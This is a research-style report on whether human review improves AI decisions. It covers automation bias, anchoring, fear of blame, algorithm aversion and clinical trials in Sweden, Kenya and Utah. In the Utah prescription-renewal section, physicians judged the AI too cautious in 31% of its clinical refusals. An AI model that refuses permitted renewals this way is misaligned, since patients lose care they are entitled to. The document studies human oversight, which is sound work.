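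The reviewer's errors also need to differ from the AI's. A doctor who makes the same mistakes as the software catches none of its errors, however careful she is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgments can be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. In the used-car experiment, people who saw that the photograph and specification assessments agreed caught only 25% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% among people who could not see the separate assessments. Both assessments came from the same model, and their agreement was not evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had kept its accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed.

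Human judgments are more useful when they are independent of the AI's. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, report that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is well documented to be more accurate than either alone. To get this benefit, a hospital would have the doctor record her opinion before seeing the AI's and let a formula weigh the two, rather than give her the power to override the AI.

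Finally, a reviewer can improve accuracy when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A claims doctor can read the policy clause an AI cites when it recommends refusing an insurance claim, but a judge has nothing comparable to look up when an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend. Judgments about whether someone is lying are similarly hard to check. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate themselves.

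Giving reviewers evidence may work better than giving them the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for fact-checkers on claims the AI was unsure about. One kind, which included search results and evidence, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgment was right and did not affect it when the judgment was wrong. A possible reason is that the evidence was still useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Other kinds raised accuracy most when the AI was right but lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

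### What the experiments found

The best-known test of whether people and AI do better together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

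People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the researchers used, an organisation would on average have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better, and it beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better. One set of experiments showed both outcomes with an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*,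 is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The gain of 0.46 measures what the AI added to people who were already better than it, not the benefit of human review. That benefit is the difference between the human and AI together and the AI alone, which the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues also reports. Adding a person improved performance by 0.30 on average, an effect that chance could explain. Performance rose by 2.20 where the human was stronger and fell by 0.53 where the AI was stronger. Organisations mostly adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff, or soon will, so the loss is more relevant to them.

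This loss is an average, however, and people with AI beat the AI alone in 165 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decisions. Most of the experiments used a single measure of performance, which can hide whether people prevented a few very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that preventing such errors could justify keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average.

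Most of these experiments tested AI that was much weaker than today's. Even within the period, the losses shrank, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. A newer synthesis by the same team suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (an effect size of 0.35).

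The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The authors ran only small checks of the agents' work, and the analysis covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the newest models. If those models are more accurate, reviewers will need an even higher ratio to improve on them.

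Dividing the work between an AI and a person looks more promising than having the person check all of it. In one experiment from the earlier meta-analysis, an AI classified the images for which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. This combination was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. The 2026 analysis also found better results when the work was divided, though it cannot establish that the division caused them.

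Explaining the AI's output to the reviewer has a weaker record. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that explanations added little to the benefit of AI support alone, and that studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. A lack of feedback may be one reason. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants received feedback on the right answers in only 10. People given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better of human and AI alone. With both, they did an estimated 0.30 better, though the range of uncertainty included zero.

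None of those studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, radiologists will learn more easily than loan officers, who don't find out whether the applicants they reject would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).

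## Why do reviewers miss AI errors or overrule correct advice?

Some reviewers miss an AI's error because they don't know enough to see it. But in experiments, people also give up answers they had right and reject advice that would have corrected them. The same people can make both mistakes. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to catch more errors but also overrule more correct advice.

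### Anchoring on the suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The researchers had simulated the AI and controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

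| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test images, so to improve on them, a reviewer had to be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to overrule a right one. The inexperienced readers were about equally likely to do either. The very experienced readers were about 2.6 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to overrule a right one, which is just enough, but there were only five of them.

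An error rate of 30% is far above what a hospital would accept. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The 30% rate inflates the total number of mistakes the radiologists made, though not necessarily the share of wrong suggestions they accepted. A bigger problem is that the study did not test the same radiologists without AI, according to the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

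In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience seems to protect reviewers, but the study had too few readers to show that it protects them completely.

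People also defer to wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has been shown. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert whose first estimate was 20% and who then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically finish about halfway between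 the two.

The experts went wrong by moving towards the AI's estimates whether this made their own better or worse. Splitting the difference with a good independent adviser is sensible, and the AI did bring their estimates closer to the truth on average. But one of the tests that depend on these estimates needs at least 25% tumour cells, and in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected the expert's judgment and 38 made it wrong. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

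Supporting evidence can make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

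The physicians judged the sources themselves, so finding an answer convincing could have led them to judge its sources generously, rather than the other way around. Even so, the result complicates the case for giving reviewers evidence. Fact-checkers in the earlier experiment could use search results without being misled by a verdict, but these physicians saw the AI's answer and its evidence together.

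### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Reviewers who have been taught about AI's weaknesses can still miss its errors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

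Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

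The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it contained errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

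The trial had no untrained group, so its results don't show whether the training helped. Everyone worked with AI, so the gap, as in the mammogram experiment, combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The physicians also worked on written cases, half of them with planted errors, and had no patient to examine. Still, the errors made them considerably less accurate, even though they had learned to question a model's output and could have ignored it. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested an added safeguard on 72 trained physicians.

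### Falling attention when errors are rare

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and a reviewer who expects the AI to be right has less reason to check. In Dell'Acqua's simple model, from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to find the right one. She checks only if her remaining doubt about the answer outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose every case looks equally doubtful, checking always reveals the right answer, and a reviewer finds checking worth the effort only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she checks everything and all her decisions are correct. If it is right 95% of the time, she checks nothing and 5% of her decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. Her accuracy is lowest when the AI is right just over 90% of the time, and returns to 100%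 if the AI is perfect.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. He told them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which he had objective scores. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew which of these they had. Those with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and on average judged the candidates more accurately.

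The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, but not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either system also did better than those without AI, and those with the perfect system did best. The case for deliberately giving reviewers a worse AI is therefore weak, but the finding about effort matters for any organisation that expects its reviewers to stay alert as the AI improves. Recruiters would have even less reason to check an AI that was wrong in 2% of cases instead of 15%.

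An AI can also draw reviewers' attention away from something it has missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in a small set of cases, so the drop may differ in routine screening.

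### Time pressure

In the tumour-cell experiment, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but the resulting estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

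Nineteen errors in each condition are too few for firm conclusions, and a countdown only roughly imitates the pressure of a working day. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, points out that real deadlines come from the number of specimens to get through. Some previous studies found that people rely on automation more when rushed, while others found that they rely on it less. Still, participants in this experiment gave the AI more weight under time pressure, which is a warning to managers who plan to give reviewers more cases because the AI has made each one quicker.

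### Advice that fits what the reviewer already believes

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, a tendency researchers call selective adherence. In a series of Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The 904 in the second were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

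The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to bias. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore less consistent than the evidence that wrong advice misleads people. If selective adherence occurs in practice, a reviewer who catches a good share of errors overall could be catching far fewer of those that harm one group.

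Reviewers can also override advice more often for some groups than for others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on Kentucky, which introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores. Judges there were then harsher than recommended more often with Black defendants than with comparable white defendants.

### Fear of blame

A reviewer can believe that the AI is wrong and still follow it, because a mistake may have worse consequences for her if she made it against the AI's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat the recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for rejecting it, such as the risk of an audit or public criticism.

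Take a judge deciding on bail. Let *D* be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and *R* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or misses the trial. The judge minimises the expected harm by releasing anyone whose probability of doing so is no higher than:

*D*/(*D* + *R*)

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge will suffer an extra personal cost *B* if a defendant released against its advice causes harm. The threshold for release becomes:

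*D*/(*D* + *R* + *B*)

If *D* is 1, *R* is 4 and *B* is 5, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% after hearing the defendant and the recommendation would order detention, even while believing that release is the better decision. Showing the judge that the algorithm is often wrong would not help if the judge already thinks it is wrong in this case. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who orders an unnecessary test because the software recommended it.

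McLaughlin and Spiess did not test their model on people. They cite Albright's research on bail, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks, but this does not establish that fear of blame is the reason. There is also evidence that reviewers can resist such pressure. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child-welfare call screeners, who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

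Other researchers recommend accountability as a way to reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced it, and in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help. The two positions are compatible if the effect of accountability depends on which decisions reviewers must justify. Reviewers who must justify only their overrides have a reason to agree with the AI, and requiring them to justify every decision would give them a reason to look carefully.

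The law does not clearly favour either following or rejecting AI advice. Sánchez notes that a clinician could be liable for following an incorrect recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Clinicians who expect more trouble from rejecting correct advice will tend to follow the AI.

### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI might also make reviewers worse at the task itself, and so less able to recognise the AI's errors. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

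Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so something else that changed over those months could explain the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or detection may vary with the season. Sánchez also objects that the cause may be a change in behaviour or organisation rather than a loss of ability. For example, doctors who had grown used to an alert might search less carefully when it was switched off, yet still recognise an adenoma when they saw one. That would be a problem for patients, but it might be reversed sooner than a loss of skill. Three months of data from one country cannot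 show whether the decline lasts, and Sánchez found no other study that directly tested for it.

### When reviewers reject good advice

Early research on algorithm aversion found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to abandon it, even when it was still more accurate than the human alternative. But Lee and colleagues describe other experiments in which laypeople gave the same advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person.

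Experts can be particularly reluctant to change their minds. Pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was correct. In their 2024 paper, the researchers suggested that automation bias might not be the main bias in AI-assisted medicine. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in 36% of the cases where the AI had offered the right one.

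Lee and colleagues tested how experts respond to model scores in real decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models disagreed about which tenth of the ranking more than 70% of applicants belonged in, but applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. We therefore cannot assume that suggestions influence people in every workplace as strongly as they do in laboratory experiments. The result does not show that the officers were wrong to give the score little weight, because they used it as one input among many and there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

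Experience sometimes gives experts good reason to distrust a tool. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

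Distrust can improve decisions in Dell'Acqua's model, because a reviewer who underestimates the AI checks cases she would otherwise have let through. But the model assumes that a reviewer who checks a case always finds the right answer. If the AI is more accurate than even a careful reviewer, checking may only make her more confident in overruling it.

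## Does AI with clinician review improve patient care?

Experiments with planted errors show how reviewers can go wrong, but few trials have measured what happens to patients when clinicians and AI work together. In a very large Swedish trial, radiologists who used AI detected more breast cancers and did much less reading. In a Kenyan trial, AI improved clinicians' notes but made no clear difference to patients' outcomes. Neither trial had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show what the clinicians' judgment added.

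The trials also differ in how they divide work between the AI and the clinician. The AI may sort cases for clinicians to examine, check a clinician's work, answer a clinician's questions, or do the work itself for a clinician to approve. Lawmakers who require human review mostly mean the last arrangement, but the evidence on it comes mainly from simulated consultations and a small pilot in Utah.

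### AI sorts and radiologists read

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial tested using software to give each examination a risk score, so that one radiologist reads those with lower scores and two read those with higher scores. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Using one reader for every examination would have reduced it by 50%, so roughly one examination in eight must have had a second reader.

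*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. The researchers then counted interval cancers, including those found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

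| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main aim was to rule out harm. The researchers decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could exclude an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed narrowly. Because that interval includes no difference, the phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline overstates this result.

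The rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, is less likely to be chance. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the two sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced between rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, though two years of follow-up cannot show whether it saved lives.

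This is strong evidence that a screening programme short of radiologists can use AI to replace most second readings. It is much weaker evidence about replacing the first reader, because a radiologist read every examination in both groups. Software that recalled women on its own might have found more or fewer cancers, and might have sent many more healthy women for tests. The trial also used AI both to sort examinations and to mark the images, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The best hint of what the remaining radiologist adds comes from the German programme described earlier, where radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

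### AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had AI review clinicians' decisions, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of its care is provided by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

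The second version runs in the background. Each time an officer finishes a key part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) checks the entry. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can reject the advice.

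*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read samples of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The authors worked for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, and both Penda and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

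Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial in the same network, which tested for an effect on patients, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned after 3 and 14 days to check for treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

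Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. For example, one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

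The tool may still have a benefit that the trial missed. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

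The earlier study's figures may help explain why fewer errors need not mean noticeably healthier patients. They imply that the reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI and a treatment error in more than half. If only about 2% of patients have a treatment failure within two weeks, most of these errors cannot be causing one in that time. Some may do harm later, and some may be faults in the record more than in the care.

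The trial did find better records. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times higher in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were similarly higher. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the panel was partly grading the AI's writing. The groups did not clearly differ on specific measures of practice, such as correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

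The officers may also have made too little use of the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

An officer could have had reasons for not following the advice that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Still, this is the opposite of the deference that experiments with planted errors found. Korom and colleagues had seen a larger effect once Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool, but the trial added no incentives to use it. Sound AI advice may achieve little if the clinician can dismiss it and nobody follows up.

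### The clinician asks the AI

The best-known trial of doctors with a chatbot is now mainly of historical interest, because it used the late-2023 version of GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

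Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so on these cases, physicians who could use the model still scored well below it.

This result challenges the assumption that a doctor with AI will do at least as well as the AI alone, but the physicians were not reviewing the model's finished answers. They had to decide what to ask it, and 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month, if at all. The researchers gave the model each full case with a prompt they had refined, so some of the gap may come from their better prompting rather than the physicians' poor judgment of the answers. The model also received a complete account of the patient's history, examination and test results, which someone has to collect in a real clinic. The model's score on its own came from only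 three runs through six cases.

Later trials have been more favourable to the combination, but results vary. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, summarise a GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and research suggesting that gains may depend on training or on how doctors and AI work together. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of students with the model and none of the others chose correctly. Physicians probably have less to gain than students. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations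 from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a model's standard advice did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy.

Cusacovich and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected share of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The comparison favoured the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

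The study also had the assistant produce suggestions in consultations where the doctor could not see them, a comparison worth copying. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor had seen it and 38.8% of the time if not. The difference could be due to chance. Many apparent cases of automation bias may therefore be mistakes the doctor would have made anyway, and a study that attributes every accepted error to the AI will overstate its influence.

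### AI acts and a clinician signs off

The arrangement closest to what lawmakers mean by human review is one in which a clinician approves work done mostly by an AI. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's g-AMIE system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat but is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or treatment advice during the chat. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks to speak to the patient.

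Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a separate group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE under the same restrictions. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the work without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Other physicians rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits, so this study, unlike the Swedish and Kenyan trials, can show what the review added.

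The reviewers made the AI's diagnoses slightly worse. They approved its message, sometimes after editing, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When they reviewed the early-career physicians' work, their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The break-even ratio predicts this pattern.

The edits did less damage to treatment plans. Reviewers also added missing advice to seek more urgent care and removed details that the patient had never mentioned. These corrections could matter more to safety than a small change in the list of diagnoses. After review, the results were still better with g-AMIE than with either human group. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study.

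A reviewer can also miss questions that the AI failed to ask. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important in each scenario, more than either human group. But a physician who reads only the transcript has to notice the missing question and then contact the patient to ask it. Vedadi and colleagues accept that their set-up did not match normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians' performance.

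In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a related Google system, AMIE, interviewed real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic and discussed possible diagnoses with them. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although it worked only from the text chat, without medical records. This suggests that AMIE can produce work worth reviewing, but the study did not test whether a physician's sign-off improves that work.

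### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is letting a company called Doctronic automate a simpler task, renewing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Its AI interviews patients and decides whether to recommend renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months.

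The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Counting approval by either physician, agreement rose to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more.

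These are agreement rates, with all the weaknesses described earlier. Doctronic's own physicians supplied them, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in April that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and drug interactions, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. A physician who approves a renewal from the AI's summary can't show that the board is wrong, because the problem might have emerged only in an examination or a blood test.

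After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. A practitioner still had to authorise every request at that stage, so the safety record reflects the AI and the practitioner together. The record was also short, and even if 250 patients in a row come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%.

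The pilot is due to reduce this review before anyone has measured what the review contributes. Healthesystems describes a second phase in which clinicians check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check a 10% sample. Meanwhile, the state has widened the programme. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three pilots approved in October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

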